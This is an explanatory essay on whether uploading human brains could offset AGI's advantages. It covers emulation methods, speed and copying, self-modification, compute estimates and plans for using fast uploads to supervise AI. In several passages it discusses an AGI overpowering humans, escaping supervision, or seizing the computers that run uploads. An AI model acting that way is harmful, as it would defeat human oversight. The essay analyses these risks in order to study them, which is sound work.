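# Whole brain emulation and AI safety: would uploading humans reduce the power gap with AGI?

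## What a brain emulation is and what the power gap consists of

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. No laboratory has come near doing this for a human being. Some writers on AI risk nonetheless see it as a possible defence against artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a careful and well-meaning engineer and runs her as software while other laboratories are building AGI. The engineer is called the original, and the person running on the computer is called an upload, whether or not she counts as the same person. The upload might think faster than anyone alive, and there might soon be a thousand copies of her. The question is whether this would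 make everyone else safer.

The answer depends partly on how faithfully the emulation copies the engineer, because a copy with her skills but not her scruples would make a poor guardian. It also depends on what she would gain by becoming software, and on how much of an AGI's advantage over ordinary humans that would offset.

### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out three steps: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan as a model, and running the model.

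Scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it, at least with present methods. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, typically with an electron microscope. The images must show individual synapses, the junctions at which one neuron signals to another. Software then traces each cell from section to section, identifies its type and its synapses, and estimates the numbers the model needs, such as the strength of each connection. The result includes a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. A computer then runs the model by applying a rule to each component for how its state changes from moment to moment. The model also needs a simulated body and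 surroundings, because a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to react to and no way to act.

Building a brain emulation doesn't require a complete theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders must know what the brain's parts are and how each responds locally, but need not know how the parts together produce thought. They acknowledge that some understanding is necessary, because somebody has to decide which data matter and check whether the emulation behaves correctly.

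Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, placing recordings of the living brain's activity alongside maps of its structure, because a wiring diagram alone does not show firing rates, timing or the properties of synapses. Recording every neuron of a living mammal looks extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose learning how to infer function from structure by studying small animals, the only ones with complete connectomes so far, and then applying the result to larger brains.

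### How much detail is enough

Both reports use "simulation" for a system that reproduces another system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version of this distinction. If a system has state x(t) and input I at time t, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with update rule F, simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brain emulations would probably fail this strict test, because chaotic dynamics would eventually make any copy diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the noise already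 present in the brain, so that whatever the upload does is something the original could have done.

That leaves open how much biological detail the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions in and between molecules. Modeling the brain at a coarse level requires a deep understanding of what its parts do, while modeling it at a fine level requires enormous computing power. Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what they call scale separation, a level below which the details don't affect how it functions. Computers have such a level, so an emulator of an old machine can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. Emulation will not work if brains are like turbulent fluids, which lack such a level.

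The consensus among experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the chemistry inside cells. The poll was informal, and a few participants gave answers well above or below that range. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved, and list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might matter.

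The level matters for safety because a model could behave like a human without reproducing any particular person. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation, the next level up, also keeps most of the memories and skills of the brain it came from. A laboratory that chose the engineer for her character would need an individual emulation, but even the test for that level concerns memories, skills and responses, so it covers her values only as far as they show in her behaviour. A model of part of a brain, or a crude model of a whole one, is a partial emulation, and the engineer's record of good conduct would be weak evidence about how it would behave.

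### What separates an upload from other AI

De novo AI, such as today's large language models, is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) points out that an AGI built on computer-science principles may bear little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Research on it overlaps with research on emulation. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that the data needed for emulation could yield insights that help people build neuromorphic AI.

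A chatbot that imitates somebody is easier to mistake for an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model that learns from a person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the internal state of the brain that wrote it, so the model picks up patterns in the text without capturing their causes. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Such a chatbot is de novo AI. Training it on decades of recordings instead of a diary would presumably improve the imitation in familiar circumstances. But the recordings would offer little evidence about how the system would behave if it had power over everyone else, which matters most for safety, because hardly anyone's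 records cover that situation.

### The four parts of the power gap

The power gap is the difference between what humans and AGI can each bring about. Sotala uses a broader notion than intelligence, optimisation power, which is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals and depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, Salamon gave four reasons to expect faster change from AGI: copying, speed, easier coordination and self-improvement. An upload is also software, but would benefit from some of these advantages more than others.

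Emulations can be copied. A human child needs two or three decades before doing productive work, as Sotala observes, whereas a second copy of a trained engineer costs only the hardware to run it. Salamon adds that if computers accumulate for years before AGI software arrives, the number of AGI copies could reach the billions very quickly. The same would hold for uploads if there were enough computers to meet their heavier demands.

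Speed depends more on the hardware. The speed-up of an upload is the ratio of her subjective time to clock time. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. The engineer would have this advantage once a computer could run her faster than real time, which might not be possible at first because an emulation takes so much computing. Adding processors also has a limited effect. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. With f at 90 per cent, a hundred processors give a little over nine times the speed, and adding more can never bring it to ten times. The brain is massively parallel, so f could be much higher for an emulation, but even a very large computer would not necessarily run one very fast.

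Coordination is harder to judge. A thousand copies of one engineer start out with the same aims and memories, so they may have less need than a thousand strangers to negotiate, check one another's work and guard against cheating. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, describes a future economy in which whole teams are usually copied together. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But that selection would take time, and the first copies of an ordinary person need not behave that way. They would begin to diverge as soon as they had different experiences, and Sotala allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

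Self-modification is the advantage that an upload may not get. An AGI that found a paper describing a better version of one of its algorithms could swap it in. Better algorithms can bring large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance rose about 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, roughly 1,000-fold from better hardware and 43,000-fold from better algorithms. If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, the result is recursive self-improvement.

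A brain is hard to modify in these ways. Salamon likens it to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part disrupts others. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, observe that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas engineers must be able to modify an AGI to manage it as a software project. They had in mind traditionally programmed AGI. Large trained networks are also hard to take apart and understand, so the contrast is probably less sharp than it looked in 2015. Unlike biological humans, uploads could at least try a change on a copy and go back to the unaltered version if it failed. How much improvement this trial and error would find is unknown, and some harmful side effects might take years to appear.

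The uploaded engineer would also keep her weaknesses. Sotala lists biases and faulty rules of thumb among the disadvantages human minds have compared with digital ones, and a faithful copy reproduces them.

### Identity and consciousness

The engineer herself may care more about whether the upload has experiences at all, and whether it is she who wakes up in the computer. If scanning destroys her brain and the answer to either question is no, she has died and left a convincing copy. Sandberg and Bostrom separate both questions from whether the upload reproduces an individual's behaviour. In their terms, "mind emulation" requires subjective states of the same kind as the original's. "Personal identity emulation" requires the upload to be a continuation of the original, so that it would be rational for her to care about its future as her own. They include both on their scale for completeness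 but set them aside because they are poorly understood and hard to test.

Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a population of uploads working to protect against AGI would help even if they lacked consciousness or were different individuals from the originals. Other people's protection depends on what the uploads do. A conscious upload whose character had changed would protect them less well than an unconscious one that acted exactly as the original engineer would have. Questions about consciousness and identity still matter for who would volunteer for scanning and what everyone else would owe to uploads that can suffer.

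### The claims in dispute

Disagreement about uploading as a defence against AGI comes down to three claims. One is that uploads could keep up with AGI. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) writes that humans will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run. If so, uploading or something like it would be necessary for keeping up, but not necessarily sufficient.

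Another claim is that uploads would be safe, or friendly, meaning that their motives would reliably leave other people safe and well off even when the uploads could overpower them. 80,000 Hours thinks it fairly likely that an emulation would have similar motives to the brain it copies, but adds that humans can be "untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel".

A laboratory uploads particular people, so uploading would not necessarily give humanity as a whole the level playing field with AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe as the aim of human enhancement. A thousand fast copies of one engineer would narrow the gap between her and AGI, but would open a new one between her and everyone who stayed biological.

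## The case that uploading would let humans keep up with AGI

People who favour uploading as a defence against AGI have at least three different plans. In the parity plan, humans become digital minds and compete with AGI as equals. In the substitution plan, uploads do much of the work that companies and governments would otherwise want AGI for, reducing demand for it. In the head-start plan, a laboratory uploads a small trusted team before AGI exists, runs it very fast, and relies on it to work out how to make AGI safe. These plans rest on different assumptions. For example, parity requires wide access to uploading, but access hardly matters for a head start because it might need only a dozen people.

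### Joining the machines as equals

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, argued that intelligent machines would threaten human existence even if they were benevolent, because they would occupy the same ecological niche as humans. Even a machine only as clever as a person would cost less to make and maintain, and could work without tiring. Machines would also improve much faster than people, who depend on biological evolution. Moravec didn't think holding back was a real option. A country that gave up technological progress would lose to its military or economic rivals, and if all of humanity gave it up, it would eventually meet a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, that it was too weak to survive. Humans might be able to keep up, he wrote, "but only by profoundly changing ourselves".

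In *After Life* (1989), Moravec argued that changes milder than uploading would not let humans keep up with machines. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but those brains would still consist of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of the time already switched billions of times. Surgeons might transplant a brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would stay as limited as before. He concluded that the mind has to leave the brain. In his scenario, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures the activity of the top layer of tissue and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to let the program take over from the tissue. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer. Once the whole brain has been replaced, her mind runs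 on a computer whose speed she can increase a thousandfold. She can also copy herself and edit her own program. Moravec thought that this could make people "full, unfettered players" alongside the machines.

Safety was not his main concern. In 1978 he thought it might not be so bad if machines inherited the universe, since they would take human culture with them. He offered uploading as an alternative for people who did not want to be surpassed.

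In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2011) also starts from competition. He expects minds that can adapt to many environments to dominate wherever intelligent life spreads. Human minds evolved to spread genes in Earth's biosphere, but people care more about the survival of their minds than of their DNA, so he proposes moving those minds onto other hardware. He considers emulation the most conservative way to do this because it copies the brain's operations as they are. It would also make all those operations accessible, so people could try small changes to their abilities, or even to what they find rewarding. Koene admits that most changes could be dangerous, since human intelligence may depend on a fine balance. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he nevertheless considers uploading more feasible and more reliable than plans to build a safe AGI. This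 preference makes some sense, because societies have long experience of keeping people of roughly equal ability in check, but none of controlling a mind far more capable than any of their members.

Humans might also merge with computers gradually, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *Reinventing humanity* (2006). Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to him a sequence that starts with brain–computer interfaces, moves on to tiny robots inside the brain, and ends with full uploading. Kurzweil grants that connecting brains directly to computers would let humans keep pace with AGI for only a couple of extra decades, presumably because the biological part would hold back the rest. The New Republic's *The Prophet* describes his career as an attempt to correct the popular image of AI as an external threat. If Kurzweil is right that most "human" intelligence will become non-biological, AGI will largely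 be something people have become, so they will hardly need to keep up with it. But a power gap would remain if somebody also built an AGI with no human part.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for the parity version by elimination. He considers four options for humans in a world with far more intelligent AI: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Extinction is obviously undesirable, and isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Living among the machines as inferiors may be unworkable because the machines would be so much faster, and it would make human lives seem less significant. He allows that this might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer. That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading and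 then enhancing the uploads.

Chalmers's argument shows that integration would put humans in a good position, but not that they would be safe before they reached it. He allows that AGI might come first and enhance humans afterwards because its designers had made it value doing so. In that case, someone would already have worked out how to make AGI safe, and uploading would be one of the benefits. The robot surgeon in Moravec's scenario raises the same difficulty, since a machine able to perform that operation must already be very capable and cooperative. Parity would protect people only if uploading arrived before AGI could overpower them, most people had access to it, and uploads kept improving for as long as AGI did.

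Parity would do most to close the gap in speed and copying, provided uploads had enough hardware. It might also help with coordination. Moravec imagines people merging selected memories, which would let them share skills and attitudes directly instead of describing them. Self-modification is the hard part, and his scenario shows why speed alone would not be enough. A person thinking a thousand times faster would live through more than eighty subjective years in a calendar month. Moravec expects her to become bored almost at once and to edit her program so that boredom sets in later. She would then need a larger short-term memory to follow her longer trains of thought, and a larger long-term memory to store a lifetime of experience every month.

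These edits are easy in the scenario because the surgeon thoroughly understands how the brain works. An emulation built without that understanding might give people speed and copies but no reliable way to redesign themselves. Moravec himself later wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that uploads would have to stop being human to compete.

### Doing the work that AGI would do

In the substitution version, uploads only have to be good enough that fewer people want to build AGI, even if they don't match the best possible AGI. Suppose a drug company wants a larger and faster research department than it could staff with biological scientists. It could pay to develop AGI, or it could run a thousand copies of one excellent uploaded chemist. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hanson expects employers to want copies of uploads who are good workers, and expects at least some uploads to agree to be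 copied. If enough employers chose uploads over AGI, AGI developers would have fewer customers and would probably make slower progress, leaving more time for safety research.

Uploads could also do the most important work, where a mistake about a machine's motives would be hardest to undo. A government that wanted superhuman help might have to choose between an AGI that experts believed to be safe and a thousand fast uploads from different professions. If the experts were wrong, there might be nobody able to stop the AGI, whereas if a few uploads turned out to be dangerous, the others could resist them because they would be equally fast. Brains are also hard to edit, so an upload with bad intentions would probably gain power slowly enough for others to notice.

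This reasoning assumes that the uploads fail independently. A flaw in the scanning method that weakened everyone's empathy would affect all thousand at once, and a thousand copies of one person would share that person's faults. But Chalmers gives a reason to prefer the uploads if the group is varied and the emulation process is good. He expects AI derived from human brains to have the same basic values as its sources, including their imperfections, though humans at least understand those imperfections well. His first maxim for handling the transition is to develop such human-based AI before any other kind, if possible.

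The substitution version also covers supervision. A person can check an AI system's proposed action before it is carried out, but this takes time and costs money. An upload running a thousand times faster could do a ten-minute review in 0.6 seconds. The laboratory could copy her to review many proposals at once, and Salamon points out that it could save a copy when she was most productive and restart from it whenever the current one tired. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automated trading as an area where decisions are made in fractions of a second, too fast for human approval. They expect other competitive, high-stakes fields, including warfare, to rely increasingly on autonomous systems for similar reasons. The upload would experience half a second as more than eight minutes, so she could keep human judgement in some decisions that biological people are too slow to make. She would also have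 longer to study a plan that was beyond her, though the extra time would not guarantee that she understood it.

A society with many uploads might also be harder for a rogue AI to attack. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an attacker who seized the computer running an upload could replace her with a mind loyal to the attacker. Malware could kill uploads, so they would have strong reasons to demand secure computers and watch for unauthorized programs. These precautions would also help against AGI. But such a society would need an enormous number of computers capable of running minds, so an AGI that did break in would have far more to take over.

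The weakest assumption is that uploads would reduce the effort going into AGI. Uploads would make up a smaller share of the workforce if AGI were cheaper, and it might well be, since uploads need rest, may refuse work and have a claim to decent treatment. Moravec's point about competition between organisations applies here, because a company that insisted on uploads would lose business to one that used tireless machines. Even if uploads did reduce the share of the economy devoted to AI, they might enlarge the economy enough to increase total spending on it. If that share fell from 2 to 1 per cent while the economy grew fourfold, spending on AI would double. Some of the uploads would also be AI researchers, and Salamon says that if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster.

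So the substitution version probably works only alongside laws or agreements that restrain AGI research. Uploads could make those restraints easier to tolerate, because people could get much of what they wanted from AGI without building it. The power gap would open later and in a world with better supervision, but only the uploads' own speed and numbers could make it narrower once AGI arrived.

### Uploading a team first

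In the head-start version, uploads would have to be much faster than the biological people trying to build AGI, but they would not have to rival AGI itself. Salamon and Shulman begin by observing that developers in an arms race have an incentive to sacrifice safety for speed. A developer with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful, and emulation might turn a short lead into a very long one.

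Salamon uses the example of the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. Suppose the leading developer in a similar race acquired uploads first and had enough hardware to run them a thousand times faster than real time. A four-year lead would give the uploads 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures without a competitor close behind. At a hundred times real time they would have 400 years, which is still far longer than the whole history of AI research.

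This argument depends almost entirely on speed. Copying would help if the developer had spare hardware, and a team made up partly of copies might find it easier to coordinate. The uploads would not need to modify themselves, which avoids a risk Salamon warns about, that brains can quickly become inhuman once people start editing them. She treats emulation as an unstable stage that leads either to AGI or to a lasting halt in research, and its value depends on how well people use the time.

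### How much time the team would really have

The team would first need the "lot of hardware" that Salamon mentions. If the developer's computers could run 1,000 uploads in real time, and computing power can be divided freely between speed and number of uploads, they could run twenty people at a speed-up of 50. Over four years, those twenty would have 200 subjective years each, far short of 4,000. Running all twenty at a thousandfold speed-up would take twenty times as much hardware. Even then, Amdahl's law might limit how much speed the extra processors add. And if the first uploads ran slower than real time, the team would have less than four subjective years each.

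A rich government could get as much total thinking as fast uploads provide by hiring more people. Twenty uploads working for 200 subjective years put in 4,000 person-years, the same as a thousand biological researchers working for four years. The uploads' advantage is that each step in their work can build on the last for two centuries. The developer also needs only twenty people it trusts, rather than a thousand. These advantages matter more for a problem that requires long chains of reasoning than for one that many people could work on in parallel.

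The team would also have to wait for anything that did not speed up. Moravec notes that if everything inside and outside a mind accelerates equally, the mind notices no difference, but a fixed physical delay feels longer to a faster mind. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological human, a day-long laboratory test would feel like nearly three years, and waiting for a biological official to finish a ten-minute phone call would feel like about a week.

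Even a little waiting greatly reduces the benefit of a speed-up. Let s be the speed-up and w the fraction of the work, measured at ordinary human pace, that cannot be sped up. If an uploaded team can do nothing useful while it waits, Amdahl's law implies that it will progress 1/(w + (1 − w)/s) times as fast as a biological team. With a thousandfold speed-up and no waiting, it would do 4,000 years of the biological team's work in four years. If 1 per cent of the work has to wait, that falls to about 364 years, and if 10 per cent has to wait, to a little under 40. A hundredfold speed-up would already give almost 37 years in the 10 per cent case, so most of the extra speed is useless there.

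How much of the work would have to wait depends on what making AGI safe involves. Proving theorems and reading code are mostly thinking, but much current safety research consists of training AI models and testing how they behave, and speeding up the researchers would not speed up the computers that train the models. A ten-day training run would feel like 27 years to an upload running a thousand times faster than a human. The team could plan its experiments carefully in the meantime and work on several problems at once, so the formula is probably too pessimistic for a well-organised group. Even 40 years' worth of work in four would be much better than what developers in a close race could expect.

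Rivals might also cut the time short. If another developer obtained equally fast uploads after one year, the first team would have had its thousand subjective years, but the two teams would then be racing again, with the same temptation to neglect safety. A rival might not have to make its own uploads, because an upload is software that spies could steal. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the team might avoid trading safety for speed only if enough subjective time passed before anyone else implemented their own version.

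A rival might not need uploads either. If a company working on de novo AI were two years away from AGI, the team's lead would be two years, however far behind everyone else was in emulation. In Salamon's example, a lead in the race is also a lead in emulation, but the country ahead in brain scanning might be behind in AI. The team might have to persuade other developers to wait, or prevent them from continuing, to make full use of its time.

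### Computers that get no faster

The delays that hold up the team's experiments would also make AI programs easier to supervise. As computers improve, an AI program can usually do more in the time its supervisor takes to read a line of its output. But uploads run on computers too, so they would speed up as well. If new chips were ten times as fast, a program would take ten times as many steps each second, but an upload would also experience ten times as much subjective time, so the program would seem no faster to her than before.

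Salamon illustrates the point with a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. "Moore's Law of Mad Science" holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as improving technology makes the job easier. Salamon says the law would stop applying to uploads who sped up with their computers, and that the speedup would help them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

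The effect applies to faster chips but not to a greater number of them. If the laboratory gave an AI program ten times as many processors, the program could consider more possibilities in each subjective second, while an upload already running as fast as her brain's structure allowed would gain nothing. Better algorithms would also let the program accomplish more with each step. Faster hardware would make it easier for uploads to watch a given program, but they could still fall behind a program that was becoming larger or more efficient.

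### What the team would do with its time

Sotala and Yampolskiy would let the team work on any of the other approaches to AGI safety. They also suggest that uploads could help an AGI learn human values. The AGI could examine an upload's brain to infer her goals directly, and she could tell it when it was wrong. This might avoid some of the difficulty of writing human values down, although the AGI would be learning the values of whoever happened to be uploaded.

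If AGI arrived before the team had finished, the uploads would already have some of AGI's advantages and might be able to control it for a while. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising way to enhance human abilities. They don't expect it to be a lasting solution, because they think AGI will probably outperform uploads in every field eventually. But the head start only has to last until somebody can build a safe AGI.

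During that time the team might hold tremendous power, so Sotala and Yampolskiy add that its members would have to be "extremely reliable and trustworthy". Outsiders would find this hard to check because, at a thousandfold speed-up, the team would live through nearly three years between an inspector's daily visits.

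## The case that AGI would still outmatch uploaded humans

Moravec and Kurzweil, two of the best-known advocates of merging with machines, both doubted that people could keep up with machines for long and still be human. A mind that evolved to run a body uses a computer inefficiently. Estimates of the computing power an emulation needs roughly indicate how large this disadvantage would be.

### A human mind in a digital economy

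In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec imagines uploads and AI programs sharing a vast computer network, where they sell their work to pay for memory and computing time. They shrink and eventually disappear if they cannot earn enough. He compares an upload in this economy to a person in a diving suit trying to keep up with dolphins.

An uploaded human would need a simulated body, because people who lose all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Moravec estimates that a brain would take up less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and that a body and its surroundings might need a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could manage without a simulated body or surroundings.

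An upload's body would also slow down her work. A chess program works directly on a compact mathematical description of the position and draws a board only for human players. An upload would have to see data as familiar objects, such as coins for account entries, and her brain would then have to turn those objects back into abstractions.

The storage estimate is a guess, and probably too high for an upload at work, since the computer need only simulate the details she would notice. Biological programmers also do a great deal with just a screen and a keyboard. But an upload would still use some computing resources that a native program doesn't need, and Moravec expects strong pressure to reduce them. She could first delete her simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses, then replace her innermost mental processes one by one with more efficient programs bought from the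 AIs. The resulting mind might think very clearly, but Moravec says nobody could still consider it human. He allows that a few uploads might avoid this by selling art with a human flavour.

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the engineer Kevin Warwick doubted the usefulness of uploading for the same reasons in a 1998 book, although he also suggested that people could enhance themselves by becoming cyborgs. The strength of the argument depends on how much more an upload costs than an AI that does the same work. Customers who trusted human minds more might pay 10 per cent extra for an upload, but hardly anyone would pay a hundred thousand times as much.

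### The shrinking human share of a merged mind

People might instead add computers to their own brains. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thinks that the brain would soon contribute almost nothing to the combination. In *The Artilect War*, he calculates that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with about ten thousand connections that signal at most ten times a second. He imagines a hand-held computer that stores one bit on every atom and can switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second. It would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, so a brain connected to it would do roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the work. He makes the same point in a Vice interview, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, using a computer the size of a grain of sand. He predicts that people who fear such machines will see little difference between one of them and an advanced cyborg.

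De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and they are still far from doing so. But the argument doesn't need numbers this large. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) reaches the same conclusion from the steady growth of computing power. Hawking had suggested that humans keep up with AI through genetic engineering and direct connections between brains and computers. Kurzweil rejects genetic engineering as too slow, because machines would pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. He supports connecting brains to computers, which could add trillions of new connections to the hundred trillion a brain already has. But he expects this to help for only a couple of decades, until around the middle of the century, because the biological part of the hybrid would eventually be trivial.

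Suppose the artificial part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year. After ten years the brain provides about 0.1 per cent of the total, and after twenty years about one millionth. An upload has no biological part and can at least run faster when chips improve. But her emulated brain would have a fixed structure, so if she attached AI modules that kept growing, its share of the combined mind would shrink in the same way.

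The human part of an extended mind could control the whole while doing little of the processing, much as a ship's captain decides where the ship goes while supplying almost none of the power that moves it. The comparison holds only if the rest of the mind has no aims of its own and the human part understands enough to steer it. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that much depends on the kind of extension. An artificial addition with the same architecture as the brain might leave someone roughly human-like if it merged with the original gradually, whereas programs very unlike a brain could change how the original part worked. A brain-like extension would probably be less efficient than the best AI, though, so whoever chose it would again be accepting a disadvantage to stay human.

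### Why a brain is hard to upgrade

Engineers can improve a machine one part at a time if each part has a limited job and affects the others only in known ways. A mechanic can fit a better battery without redesigning the brakes. AI developers can often do something similar, for example by giving a system a larger memory store or a program for exact arithmetic. Sotala lists the design of new mental modules as an advantage of digital minds.

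Natural selection kept whatever worked, which left the brain a tangle that Salamon compares to spaghetti code. The same neurons can contribute to several abilities, and the connections that store a person's memories also take part in her thinking. To let the uploaded engineer hold a hundred items in mind at once instead of a handful, technicians would have to find what sets the limit and then adjust everything in her brain that relies on it, such as how she directs her attention, without changing her in other respects. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's comparison with flight, in which working out the principles of aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it healthy.

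Large trained networks, like uploads, are hard to edit directly, but developers can redesign them, retrain them from scratch and discard failed attempts. A laboratory that did this to an upload would lose the person it had chosen, and discarding a failed attempt might amount to killing someone. Laboratories would trust an upload because she resembles a particular person, and to keep that resemblance they would have to give up the most powerful method of improving her.

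Milder ways to improve uploads would remain. Salamon observes that evolution improved brains through variation, and that uploads could likewise try variations in biology and education, then copy whichever version worked best. This could produce a large number of very capable people. It seems less likely to produce minds far beyond the best humans unless the changes were fundamental, and fundamental changes are the most likely to alter a person's character. 80,000 Hours warns that emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI, in which case people would still have a reason to build those other forms.

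### What it costs to run an upload

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to emulate a human brain in real time. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, gives their figures for the three levels of detail that experts at the Oxford workshop considered most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model that also included the electrical behaviour within each neuron would need 10²², and one that tracked the chemistry inside cells would need 10²⁵. These figures exclude the simulated body and surroundings. The most detailed model needs ten million times as many operations as the simplest, so any estimate of how many uploads the world could support is extremely uncertain.

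Some later estimates are lower, but they concern the computation needed to match the brain's performance rather than to emulate it. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. One method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to match its performance. Another starts with a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximately replicate, and scales up from there. AI Impacts reports comparisons by the engineer Eric Drexler, which suggest that about 10¹⁵ operations a second exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

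Carlsmith's figure is for a machine that can do what brains do, which need not behave like any particular person. The figure is therefore very optimistic for an upload. It may be more realistic for AGI, which would strengthen the argument that uploads would fall behind. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough for human-level work but emulating a particular person takes at least 10¹⁸, an AGI could provide the same ability with a thousandth of the computing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy give a reason to expect such a difference. An emulation might have to reproduce the low-level details of a brain, whereas designers could choose principles for an AGI that run efficiently on existing computers.

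The number of uploads that a data centre could run is N = C / (r × s), where C is its total computing power, r is the computing power needed to run one emulation at normal speed, and s is the speed-up. If a large data centre in 2026 draws one gigawatt, and each AI chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the data centre could power 500,000 chips. If each chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, C is 10²¹ operations a second.

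The same chips could run AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses that many numbers to produce each token, and each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would need 2 × 49 billion × 50, or about 5 × 10¹², operations a second. An upload that needs 10¹⁸ operations a second would use as much computing power as about 200,000 of these agents. The data centre could run about 200 million such agents.

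| Assumed basis for the cost of an upload | Operations a second (r) | Uploads at normal speed | Uploads at a thousandfold speed-up | Agents for the cost of one upload at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's performance | 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10²² | None (one at a tenth of normal speed) | None | 2 billion |
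| Chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | None (one at a ten-thousandth of normal speed) | None | 2 trillion |

The developer in the head-start example, whose computers could run a thousand uploads in real time, would need this entire data centre if each upload required 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the emulation had to include the chemistry inside cells, one upload using the whole data centre would take more than 27 years to live through one subjective day.

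These calculations assume that the chips are always fully busy, which would not be true of uploads or agents. The agents' chips often have to wait for data from memory when generating text. An upload's chips would constantly have to exchange signals, and a high speed-up would make that harder. Neurons signal on a scale of about a millisecond, which becomes a microsecond at a thousandfold speed-up. Light travels only 300 metres in that time, so if an upload ran on an entire data centre, its signals might not cross it fast enough. The figure for the agents also leaves out the extra work of referring back to long texts.

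### A token and a second of thought

The figures compare computation but don't measure ability, because an agent's token and a second of human thought are different units of work. If an upload runs at 10¹⁸ operations a second, one second of its thought takes as much computation as about ten million tokens, enough text to fill about 75 novels. Nobody knows how many tokens would match a second of an expert's thought. For some tasks no number might be enough, because if one agent lacked the judgement to notice a flaw in a plan, 200,000 copies of it might all miss it too.

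An AGI would have the judgement by definition, so the main uncertainty about it is how much computing it would need. It might need far more than the agent in the example, but even if it needed a hundred times as much, an upload running at 10¹⁸ operations a second would still use as much computing as 2,000 AGIs. The AGI would match the upload's computing needs only if it needed 200,000 times as much as the agent. That is possible in principle, but it would mean that engineers had found no way to achieve general intelligence with less computing than a detailed copy of a brain needs.

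### Whether cheaper emulation would help

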